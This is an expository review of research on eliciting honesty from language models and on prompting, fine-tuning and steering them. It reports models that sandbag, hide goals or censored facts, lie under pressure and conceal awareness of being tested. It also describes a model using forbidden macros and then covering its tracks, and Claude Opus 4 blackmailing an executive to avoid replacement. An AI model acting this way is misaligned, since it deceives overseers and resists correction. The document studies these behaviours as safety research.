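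In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared techniques for making models more honest in five settings. Three of the settings used a password-locked model, a model that denied having encoded instructions, and a model trained to hide its goals. In the other two, an ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered falsely under pressure. For instance, it answered a multiple-choice question about capturing wi-fi passwords correctly when the question was neutral, but chose the wrong option when the user said they wanted to steal a neighbour's password.

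The researchers used no correct answers from the settings being tested, to mimic the cases where honesty matters most, in which nobody can check what the model says. On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honest behaviour raised this to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced a special mode for completely honest text raised it to 65%.

Wang and colleagues chose questions that the models usually answered falsely, so the 27% baseline does not estimate how often Claude is honest. In the wi-fi setting, the baseline was zero by design. Results also varied widely around the 65% average. The best combination reached about 80% or more in three settings, but on the password-locked model it recovered only 58% of the unlocked performance. In the auditing game, a single correct demonstration had fully unlocked such models. The contrast suggests that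 eliciting knowledge is much easier when somebody already has a correct answer to show the model, which nobody has in the diamond problem.

Fine-tuning made the most difference for the model with hidden goals, where it achieved 36% honesty, compared with 10% for prompting. But four attempts with an honesty prompt were about as likely to include an honest answer as a single attempt with the best technique. Repeated prompting is therefore useful to an investigator who can check a confession, but not to someone who has no way to tell which of the four answers is honest.

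Models were often better at recognising their lies than at avoiding them. Wang and colleagues quoted the models' own answers back to them and asked whether the quotations contained false statements. This gave an AUC of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, and honesty training and prompts raised it to 0.88. Adding a vector for honesty to the models' internal states gave only 0.54. The researchers also tried probes but dropped them after poor results in early trials. They caution that both methods might have worked better with more development.

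### Facts that ordinary models withhold

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided the artificial set-ups by using models that already withhold information. Models from several Chinese developers are trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about the destruction of Uyghur cemeteries, Qwen3-32B usually answered that the claim had no factual basis, but it occasionally described the reports accurately, which is evidence that it has the information.

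The researchers started with 960 questions generated by GPT-5.2 and kept 90 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts using an uncensored model's answers, which other models then checked. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights revealed 26% of the facts when it answered each question ten times. It revealed 73% after fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so those facts must have come from the model itself.

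Some prompts also worked well. One dropped the chat format and gave the model an unfinished document in which a censored AI had answered badly and an "unbiased AI" was about to answer better. Another put 16 general questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Both also made the answers of DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B considerably more honest. But having the model write the user's message, one of the best techniques in Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, made answers worse.

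The examples seem to have worked mainly for reasons unrelated to honesty, since answers to random chat questions also helped, as did further training on ordinary chat data. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of the most successful techniques impair the model's ability to hide information rather than encourage it to be honest. The difference may not matter to an investigator, but it makes these techniques hard to rely on, because a developer could make the censorship more robust without knowing anything about honesty.

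No technique removed all the false statements. The choice of questions probably made elicitation easier, since the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over those they always refused.

Larger models do not necessarily reveal more of what they know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks models neutral questions to find out what they believe, then pressures them to say something else. Larger models were more often correct about the facts but no more honest under pressure. *Seamless Deception* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its subtitle that larger models are "better knowledge concealers".

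### Did the model believe otherwise?

All these experiments depend on knowing that a false answer is a lie and not a mistake. *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A lie detector may fail on such a model because the model isn't lying. The study provides 13 models whose hidden beliefs the researchers verified in the models' written reasoning.

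But a companion post, also called *Did you lie?*, describes a problem with verification. To prove that a model is lying, the researchers have to show what it really believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Test models can therefore only contain lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting, which would exclude a model that lied consistently everywhere. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that many such difficulties apply as much to asking follow-up questions like "did you just lie?" as to reading internal states.

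Wang and colleagues had this trouble with their password-locked model. They let it continue the conversation as the user, to see whether the user would point out errors in its mathematics. The simulated user called 77% of the incorrect solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones. This is some evidence that the model could tell the difference, but it doesn't clearly show what the model believed.

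The results of probing a model's internal states also depend on how the probe is set up, much as the results of prompting depend on wording. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that recognised the right option 38.9% of the time on a Gemma 3 model. The figure was 73.5% after the researchers rescaled the internal states to correct for a few very large values.

### Why a prompted score is only a lower bound

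Governments and developers test whether models could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Prompting can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a test score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If a model solves 20% of the tasks with the best prompts anyone has tried, it can solve at least 20%, assuming that the answers haven't leaked into its training data. A better prompt or further training might raise the score to 45%, and even then the model might be able to solve more.

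Fine-tuning gives a tighter bound than prompting on what a model can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers look into training a model on the type of task being tested before measuring dangerous capabilities. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, major developers including Anthropic and OpenAI planned by 2024 to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. But Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors could usually work only with a model's inputs and outputs before its release. They couldn't train the model or read its internal states, so their results showed only what their prompts brought out.

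Even fine-tuning requires someone who has good demonstrations or can recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues expect fine-tuning to become unreliable for abilities beyond those of the people providing the demonstrations. This is a serious limitation because evaluators would most like to measure those abilities.

The claim that better models and tools have narrowed these gaps is largely true of recall. Gekhman and colleagues studied models with only 7 to 9 billion weights. The leading models in Calderon and colleagues' study encoded nearly every fact, and by reasoning they recovered about half of the ones they had missed. A model with a search engine can also look up a public fact that it can't recall. For evaluators, though, such improvements confirm that the earlier scores understated what the model could do, since the same weights may pass a test they failed a month before when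 given a better tool or more time to think.

Reasoning has done less to stop models from withholding information. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning reasoning on had no significant effect on the censored models' honesty. In Wang and colleagues' study, letting a lie detector read a model's reasoning improved the detector's AUC by only about 0.02. A search engine does not help with facts about the model itself, such as a hidden goal.

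### Telling a model that it is not being tested

A model might also perform differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested. An evaluator could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the situation is real, but the model has only that sentence as evidence. The sentence could even suggest a test, since people with real problems seldom say that they aren't running one.

Suppose a model initially puts the probability that it is being tested at 50%. If the sentence appears in 10% of tests and only 1% of real conversations, reading it should raise that estimate to 91%. These numbers are invented, and post-training may teach a model to accept such statements. But an evaluator who doesn't know what the model has learned about who writes them can't predict whether the sentence will raise or lower the model's estimate.

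In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 interpreted the scenario as real in some runs and as a test in others, so the prompt alone did not determine the model's interpretation.

Asking the model what it believes may not settle the matter either. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, and found signs that this 2026 model knew it was being tested without saying so. In one case, the model searched for files about how its work would be graded. In another, it used macros after being told not to, and added a variable suggesting that it hadn't. One of the tools described some of the model's activity as "cleanup to avoid detection". That description could be wrong, but the behaviour is a reason not to take a model's silence about being tested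 as evidence that it hasn't noticed.

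## Could a model be made safely useful by describing a favourable world to it?

Nobody has a reliable way to make a model's answers reflect the information it has when its users can't check them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could still get safe and valuable work out of a powerful model. They proposed leaving it as a predictor of text and carefully choosing which text it predicts. For example, a prompt might read like the opening of a report by researchers who had decades to work out how to make AI safe. A good enough predictor should continue it with what such researchers would have written, which people in the real world could then use.

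The approach is attractive because a predictor has no aims of its own. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips might do something drastic to get more of them. Jozdien's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* points out that a predictor asked for a lot of paperclips would describe somebody buying them from a shop, because that is the most likely way for someone to get them.

Jermyn gave the most ambitious version of the proposal in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). His prompt describes a world that, in the year 2000, bans machine learning research, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and starts spending 2% of its economic output on aligning AI with human intentions. These arrangements last until the year 4000, when researchers produce a textbook on how to align a superhuman AI. Over the next century, other researchers and machines check its proofs.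 The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the model writes the rest.

Jermyn assumed a predictor that stays accurate whatever the prompt describes, and acknowledged that much of the plan depends on this. If the model has no way to work out what 2,000 years of study would discover, asking for the textbook will not supply the missing research, just as asking for the factors of a 600-digit number does not give a model the ability to find them.

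One reader thought the idea was science fiction. He noted that the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A language model would still have to find the textbook's results, though it might likewise do so without simulating 2,000 years of history.

### Announcements and facts

A prompt can describe only what somebody in the predicted world could have observed. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a model that predicts camera footage, with the process that collected the training text as the camera. Footage of the SmartVault's diamond doesn't prove that the diamond is there. Similarly, "the lab announced success" also fits worlds where the lab was mistaken, lied or was tricked. As with the expert label on texts about snake venom, the value of the announcement depends on how often labs that haven't succeeded also make it.

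Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this with text-davinci-003, a tuned model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they made the source more impressive by adding "ARC Technical Report" to the title, after a research group called the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. They acknowledge that this does not show that the model was making its best attempt at a solution.

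One remedy is to add more observations that fit together. A prompt could describe a textbook that stays online for several days, not just on April Fools' Day, along with detailed reviews, news reports and signed endorsements from researchers. This should work well against jokes and fiction, because few people would go to so much trouble for a joke.

Adding reviewers works less well against errors that they share. Suppose each reviewer has a one in ten chance of passing a flawed textbook. Three reviewers who make unrelated mistakes would all pass it only one time in a thousand. If the same subtle flaw fools all three, the chance that they all pass it is still one in ten. If somebody forged the reviews, adding more of them doesn't help.

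Jermyn had a better answer for mathematics, which was to check the proofs in the real world. He also suggested generating several textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that people don't know how to formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI. Even a valid proof about an idealised AI wouldn't show that a real system meets the proof's assumptions.

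### Likely authors and good ones

A predictor imitates whoever probably wrote the text, who may not be the best possible author. Jermyn's example is a prompt that introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher and begins an interview with her. Even if her answers do well on a test, the model could be imitating a helpful expert, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a hostile AI that is pretending to cooperate until it can take control.

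To make the overconfident Alice less likely, Jermyn suggested including 132 theorems with Alice's proofs, which a confused person could hardly have written. But people can include only proofs they already have, so the proofs cannot show that Alice is much better than the best humans. He therefore considered a prompt stating that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that reviewers have confirmed her solutions. That prompt again relies on an announcement, and it makes Alice look less like a human.

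Jermyn proposed exposing the hostile Alice by describing a world that offers an AI some advantage at humanity's expense and checking whether Alice takes the advantage. He conceded that this test would miss an AI that caused harm slowly and subtly, for instance by nudging human culture over a very long time.

Future dates raise the same problem of authorship. A model's training data contains only text written before its training ended, so a document in it dated decades later is usually fiction or a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted when they carried earlier dates. However, it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. They concluded only tentatively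 that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

Like the essay *Taking LLMs Seriously*, they suggest labelling training texts, in this case with dates and web addresses. Another option is to train the model on text in chronological order, which would give it practice at predicting later text from earlier text. Most of that practice might cover short intervals, though, and a model that can predict next week's news may not be able to predict research decades away.

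Steiner, who distinguished prompting from conditioning on a model's internal picture of the world, raised the more general question of whether equally reasonable prompts would get similar or radically different advice from a "superhuman alignment researcher". He also warned against assuming that the model's mistakes in such an unfamiliar role would resemble a human's. If he is right, Jermyn's three versions of Alice don't cover all the possibilities, because the text may not correspond to any coherent author. Jozdien replied that in his experience larger models depended less on phrasing. That is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about a role with no real examples.

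### When the likeliest author is an AI

As AI systems improve, prompting the predictor for better work makes it more likely to imitate an AI, which Hubinger and colleagues consider a major danger of their proposal. They illustrate this with chess. A record of an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

In one test, text-davinci-002 wrote an essay on the future of AI and then completed the sentence "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When the sentence came before the essay, the model completed it with "Sophia". The essay itself might therefore have pointed to an AI author, but the test is only an illustration. Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot, and OpenAI's extra training may have inclined the model to describe itself as an AI.

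Suppose, using invented numbers, that a predictor assigns a 0.1% chance that humans will write a certain brilliant paper in the next ten years, a 0.2% chance that a trustworthy AI will write it, and a 0.3% chance that an untrustworthy AI will write one that looks just as good but contains a harmful flaw. Once the prompt establishes that the paper exists, only these three possibilities remain. Their probabilities become 17% for humans, 33% for a trustworthy AI, and 50% for an untrustworthy AI. The untrustworthy AI's probability rises this much because the other explanations were also unlikely.

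The paper could be dangerous even though the untrustworthy AI exists only in the prediction, because the predictor would write its best guess at that AI's misleading work. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who tries to say exactly what a malign superintelligence would say. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even with only human abilities behind it.

The obvious remedy is to add to the prompt that no advanced AI existed. Suppose this is true in half of the worlds where humans wrote the paper. If a prompt could establish it as a fact, only those worlds would remain, and the author would certainly be human. But the predictor would then have to describe a situation with an initial probability of one in 2,000 instead of one in 167. Small errors in its estimates matter more for a less likely situation, and fewer of its training texts are relevant. The condition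 also rules out all the papers by trustworthy AIs.

But a prompt can only supply reports that no advanced AI existed. Suppose these reports appear in the same half of the worlds where a human wrote the paper, in 5% of those where a trustworthy AI wrote it, and in 20% of those where an untrustworthy AI wrote it, since an untrustworthy AI has more reason to hide.

| Author of the paper | Probability | Share | Probability with the reports | Share with the reports |
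|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.1% | 17% | 0.05% | 42% |
| Trustworthy AI | 0.2% | 33% | 0.01% | 8% |
| Untrustworthy AI | 0.3% | 50% | 0.06% | 50% |
| Total | 0.6% | 100% | 0.12% | 100% |

The reports make a human author much more likely, but only by making a trustworthy AI author less likely. The chance that an untrustworthy AI wrote the paper is still 50%. If an untrustworthy AI could always arrange for such reports to appear, conditioning on them would raise that chance to 83%.

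Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, worked out a general rule for this worst case. They assume that a manipulative AI, if there is one, knows what people will put in their prompts and can always make it come true in its own world. It would do so to get its text in front of people in worlds it doesn't control. Let n be the predictor's initial probability that no such AI exists, and let x be the probability that the condition would come about naturally. Then:

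P(no manipulative AI | condition) = n × x / (n × x + 1 − n)

If n is 99.9%, a condition with a natural probability of 1% leaves a 91% chance that the predicted world is free of manipulation, and a condition with a probability of 0.1% leaves only a 50% chance. The initial probability of a hidden AI therefore limits how unlikely a condition people can safely impose. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the basic method may be safe only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway, because an accurate predictor will predict dangerous AIs if they really are likely.

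Jermyn objected that the AI might have to guess what people would ask for. If people chose at random among ten equally useful conditions, the AI could prepare for the right one only a tenth of the time. The reply was that, at least in simple cases, choosing at random is no safer than asking for one of the ten to happen without specifying which. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that a prompt should use the least specific condition that works. Hubinger and colleagues later added that no AI could foresee and fake everything, so the formula overstates the danger in this respect.

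Even with this danger, predicting a plan's results can be better than carrying it out. Suppose a research plan has a 10% chance of success in reality and n is 90%. The formula gives a 47% chance of a safe prediction in which the plan succeeded. This assumes that the predictor is accurate and that the predicted researchers write down a solution that works, even if they can't use it themselves. Hubinger and colleagues even consider describing a nuclear war that sets back civilisation but leaves enough researchers alive to continue their work. This would be a terrible plan in reality, but people reading the prediction could still use what the researchers wrote.

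### Prompts that look like prompts

Lucassen and Hubinger would describe a favourable world by filling the prompt with invented press statements, news articles and research papers, then ending it with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". They worried that a superhuman predictor would recognise these documents as fakes even if people worked hard on them. Jermyn advised leaving out unnecessary detail, because each detail is another chance to get something wrong.

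If the documents describe something improbable enough, the most likely explanation may be that somebody wrote them as a prompt. The model might then continue with more of the prompt, as GPT-3 did when it followed a request about the moon landing with more requests. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can prevent this by writing more convincing documents, since some things are easier to check than to forge. For instance, a document from the future might contain the factors of a number that nobody can factor today. They would prefer a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the prompt's contents were real. They expected developers to work on this for commercial reasons, because a model that only extends its users' prompts is nearly useless.

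A prediction can also affect its own accuracy. If investors trust a model that predicts a fall in the stock market, they may sell their shares and cause the fall. Training on past text does not expose a model to this effect, because its predictions could not have influenced what people had already written. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model might choose predictions that make the world easier to predict, whether or not they improve it. They think describing a world without powerful AI is more promising than telling the model that nobody will read its output.

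They also considered a model that assigns some probability to its training data coming from a simulation run by somebody else. No prompt can rule this out, because anything the prompt describes could also happen in the simulation. The problem arises only if the model assigns probability to such far-fetched sources for its data, and they offered no evidence that current models do.

### How well the remedies work

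Developers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about the years between then and now. This makes a hidden advanced AI less likely, but it also gives the model less to learn from. In the invented example, an earlier date might cut both AI figures to a tenth and, because researchers would also have known less, the human figure to a fifth. The human share would then rise from 17% to 29%, and the untrustworthy AI's share would fall from 50% to 43%. A much earlier date would help more but leave far less text for training.

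The alternative is to train on everything and describe a different past, as Jermyn's textbook prompt does. The model then has to disregard much of what it learned about real history. In Li and colleagues' forecasting tests, instructions to ignore recent events only partly worked. Those models were assistants rather than pure predictors, but they had to disregard only a few years, whereas Jermyn's prompt replaces all of history since 2000.

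Smaller steps can reduce the danger when a problem divides into independent parts. Suppose a plan has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and n is again 90%. A single prompt asking for both successes describes an outcome with a 1% chance, and by Lucassen and Hubinger's formula it has an 8% chance of being free of manipulation. If each step gets its own prompt, each prompt has a 47% chance of being free of manipulation, and the chance that both are is 22%, assuming they are independent.

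This doesn't work for research in which each step builds on the last. Putting the first result into the second prompt describes a world where a year's worth of research appeared overnight, which is even less likely than a productive year. The risk also accumulates across separate prompts. If each has a 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred does. The total would be lower if the predictor had already settled whether such AIs exist, because the prompts would then tend to be safe or unsafe together.

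The most convincing remedy is to ask for less impressive work. Suppose the prompt describes a competent paper instead of a brilliant one. If humans write such a paper in 10% of worlds and each kind of AI does in 1%, there is an 83% chance that the author is human. The paper might be no better than human researchers could write, but it could arrive much sooner. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of imitating one researcher who is well rested and in a good mood every day.

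Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for work no better than the model can actually produce, since asking for more adds risk without improving the work. Developers could try a series of increasingly unlikely conditions and stop when the results no longer improve. Someone must be able to judge those results, which gets harder as the work approaches the limits of what people understand. Hubinger and colleagues hope to reach what a group of highly capable people could do in about five years under perfect conditions. The method has a ceiling because the most likely author of work beyond any human group's ability is, almost by definition, an AI.

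Two other remedies have more obvious gaps. A prompt could describe a world in which every major developer builds AI by a safe method, so that any AI author is probably trustworthy. But whoever writes the prompt has to know which methods are safe. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict any. A few missed documents could defeat this, and even a model that predicted only human-written text could predict text that an AI had persuaded a human to write.

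Other users of the same model don't have to take any of these precautions. Training a powerful predictor is expensive, but trying a new prompt costs almost nothing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine one of the model's developers asking it about their own great-grandchildren out of curiosity and getting an answer from a future full of hostile AIs.

### Are today's assistants still predictors?

All of these arguments concern a model that only predicts. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was a plausible description of base models but were unsure about models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They called the idea that such a model is still a predictor, now restricted to the kind of text that earns high ratings, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". If the hypothesis is false, the model may instead be an agent pursuing some objective, and describing a different world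 to it would not ensure that it stopped pursuing that objective.

The hypothesis has to cover more kinds of training in 2026 than it did in 2023. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to solve problems with checkable answers and to carry out long tasks with tools. This training rewards success, whether or not the steps resemble anything a person would have written. Calling these models predictors is therefore a claim about how they work after training, and no longer a description of what developers trained them to do.

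Current assistants also fit the original proposal poorly because they receive a prompt inside markers that label it as a user's message. They don't have to infer that somebody is asking for something. An assistant given Jermyn's prompt would probably treat it as a request for fiction or speculation. Developers did make models useful, as Hubinger and colleagues expected, but mainly by training them to help the person who wrote the prompt. A developer could still give the prompt to a base model, which is closer to what the proposal requires. But newer base models learned from web text that includes much more AI writing, which makes an AI a more likely author of the text they continue.

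The idea that a language model imitates characters has lasted better than the plan to extract research from imaginary worlds. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, gives an example of human-like behaviour: Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Training a helpful assistant seems unlikely to reward that promise, but a human character might naturally make it. This example doesn't show that imitation also explains how the model behaves during a long task, where reinforcement learning has had more influence.

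Hubinger and colleagues wanted the model to imitate humans and considered it highly unsafe to ask a predictor what an AI would say. Marks and colleagues instead accept that the Assistant is an AI character and recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training data. This resembles the earlier remedy of describing a world with trustworthy AIs, except that developers apply it during training, so a user's prompt doesn't have to include that description.

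Hubinger has since judged most current models to be pretty well aligned, although he wrote in the same essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), that the hardest part of the problem was still ahead. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports in *No, alignment isn't solved* that he and the alignment researcher Jan Leike both see overseeing systems smarter than humans as the untested part. The 2023 proposal was also limited to systems below roughly that level, so good behaviour by current models doesn't show that it would work beyond it.

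A reader who replied to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* was more optimistic. He argued that current AI resembles "multitudes of humans" rather than a ruthless optimiser, contrary to what many pessimists had predicted before 2020. He expected training on long, goal-directed tasks to make models more like optimisers, but not enough to overcome their human-like starting point and the other safeguards. He gave no measurement to support this forecast.

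Behaviour alone can't easily settle the dispute. When Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, it might have been pursuing a goal or continuing the story as a character in a thriller would. Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking models whether they want money or what they would do if people tried to shut them down, and comparing their answers with humans' answers. A model much more intent on such goals than people are is probably not imitating an ordinary person. But it could be imitating an unusually ambitious one, and a deceptive model could give reassuring answers.

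## Do other ways of steering a model do better than prompting?

In direct comparisons, prompting has often worked as well as or better than changing a model's weights, sampling or internal states, and it needs far less access to the model. Some of these other methods can in principle condition a model on properties that no prompt expresses exactly.

### Fine-tuning with a reward

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's texts and adjust the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing the average score is the wrong aim for a language model. If one text scores higher than all the others, the model gets the highest average by writing that text every time. A model trained this way to be inoffensive would end up repeating its least offensive sentence, even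 if the scores were perfectly accurate.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes each text, and average this over the texts the new model writes. For an original model π and a reward r(x), the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

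π′(x) ∝ π(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Suppose a model writes only two texts. The first has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and the second has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. If β is 0.5, the second text's weight is 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the first, so its probability rises to about 0.45. If β is 0.2, it rises to about 0.94. The next table shows why training with β at 0.5 should stop at 45%:

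| Probability of the second text | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the result as the original model updated to account for the reward. Two texts with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, as they do under exact conditioning. If the reward is 1 for texts that have some property and 0 for the rest, lowering β brings the model arbitrarily close to the distribution conditioned on that property. Fine-tuning can therefore target conditions that no prompt can state, such as people rating the text as positive.

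Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one, and both failures occur.

The target can be wrong because the reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. That model makes mistakes, and training can favor texts that it overrates. People also disagree about which text is better. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known studies in which hired raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

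Training can miss the target because the model learns from texts it produces itself. If one text in a million has the property, β has to be about 0.07 for such texts to make up half the output. That value is easy to set, but the model will hardly ever write a text that earns the reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Jermyn concluded that fine-tuning suits properties that are easy to judge and not too rare to begin with. A prompt can help by making the property more common before training starts.

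The formula also assumes that developers apply the penalty explicitly and train until nothing improves. Many instead stop training once the model has moved a certain distance. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the mathematical result holds in that case, though they say such results are only suggestive of what happens in practice anyway.

### What the model learns from a reward

Jermyn's main worry was that nobody knows how a model will generalise from the texts that people score. For example, a model rewarded for positive text might learn that people are kinder than its original training data suggested, or that the law restricts what anyone may write. Either would explain why positive text had become more common. But the first would make stories of people helping each other more likely, while the second could make them less likely, because censorship suggests a world with little trust.

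This ambiguity would disappear if training reached the formula's optimum for every possible text, because the formula fixes the new probability of each one, and a model that invented a regime of censors would depart from it. But raters see only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and adjusting the model's weights also affects the probabilities of all the others. Jermyn's warning is therefore about the difference between the ideal update and the one that training performs, and making the reward more accurate on the texts that raters see does not remove that difference.

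Prompting has a similar problem, since a model has to infer what a written request implies about everything it leaves out. But a wrong inference is much easier to correct with a prompt, because the developer can add a sentence and try again immediately. Generalisation can also help developers. For example, fine-tuning censored models on honest answers about unrelated subjects led them to reveal facts they had withheld.

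### Putting labels in the training text

Another approach trains the model on labeled text so that a prompt can specify the property. Developers use a program to score each passage of the training text, put a special "good" or "bad" token before it based on the score, and train the model to predict the text as usual. After training, every prompt begins with the "good" token. Korbak and colleagues applied this idea to pretraining in 2023.

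The label is an ordinary token in the prompt, but it is much better evidence than a phrase such as "by a leading expert", because authors choose their own descriptions and impostors choose flattering ones. Developers attach the labels, so an impostor has to fool the labelling program.

This method also preserves variety, because the model learns the whole range of texts that carried the label. It keeps the bad passages in the training data as well, so the model learns what bad text looks like without producing it by default. But the model can still produce such text, and anyone who can insert the "bad" token can request it.

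Before anyone uses the model, someone has to choose the properties and run the labelling program over the entire training text, and a property that nobody thought of has no label. The label also covers only what the program measures. If the program measures politeness by the absence of swear words, the "good" token will make the model produce text without swear words, including politely worded insults. Like the author labels that *Taking LLMs Seriously* recommends, the token may also pick up associations that nobody intended.

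### Sampling with a running check

Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and filtering as two ways to reach the same target. Fine-tuning does most of its computation once, during training, while filtering leaves the model's weights unchanged but requires extra computation for every text generated.

Guided sampling uses less computation because it discards bad texts before they are finished. A common version is sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that Loula and colleagues applied to language models in 2025. The software writes many candidate texts in parallel and weights each one by how well it satisfies the condition so far. It periodically deletes candidates with low weights and duplicates those with high weights.

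In the invented example of two-word verdicts, the weights correct the error caused by the ban. The model began half of its verdicts with "not" and half with "very", so banning the word "bad" produced "not good" 50% of the time, when the correct figure was 10%. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the ban but weights each copy by the probability of the words that were still allowed. After "not", the model would have written "bad" 90% of the time, so a copy that reads "not good" gets a weight of 0.1. After "very", it would have written "bad" 10% of the time, so "very good" gets a weight of 0.9. With 1,000 copies, about 500 of each, the total weights are about 50 and 450, which gives the correct 10% and 90%.

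With fewer copies the result is only approximate, and 20 copies take about 20 times as much computation as one. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and a program that can judge an unfinished text. A grammar checker can do this well, but a program that judges whether an argument will be sound can give little guidance until the argument is nearly complete, and by then guided sampling is hardly better than filtering. If only one text in a million has a property, and nothing early in the text helps predict it, the chance that any of 1,000 copies will have it is only 0.1%. Dong and colleagues' amplified system prompts need less computation, with two runs of the model per token, but their method doesn't check whether the output has the property.

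### Steering a model's internal states

To make a steering vector for a trait, researchers usually write one set of prompts that brings out the trait and another that brings out its opposite, then take the difference between the model's average internal states on the two sets. While the model writes, software multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the states in one layer. This doesn't change the weights and takes little extra computation, but it requires access to the internal states, which users of commercial models don't have.

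Researchers can also choose the vectors by trial and error, using a reward. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, start from the same ideal distribution as Korbak and colleagues but don't change the model's weights. Their method generates several responses, scores them, adjusts a separate vector for each position in the text, and repeats. They note that such vectors can't in general reach the ideal distribution.

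For example, suppose a model writes two words, each "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the condition is that the words match. Exact conditioning gives "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, so the second word has to match whatever the first word was. But the vector at the second position is the same whichever word came first, so it can only make "yes" more likely in both cases or less likely in both. Steering could produce a match every time by pushing both words towards "yes", but then the model would never write "no no".

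In six of seven tests, on models with about 1 to 14 billion weights, the method still found a higher-scoring response on average than writing the same number of responses and keeping the best. Coherence and variety were similar. But the method needs a score for every response it tries, plus some extra computation, which removes much of steering's usual advantage in efficiency.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, is the best-known comparison of prompting with internal methods. It tests whether each method can get a model to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. It used 500 concepts for each of four test settings, on the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2.

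A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a method could not score well by including the concept in answers that ignored the request or were incoherent.

For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the software put it before the request. The main average scores were:

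| Method | What it changes | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Internal states, with an edit learned by fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Internal states, with one learned vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Internal states, with the usual steering vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal states, with a vector found without labelled examples | 0.165 |

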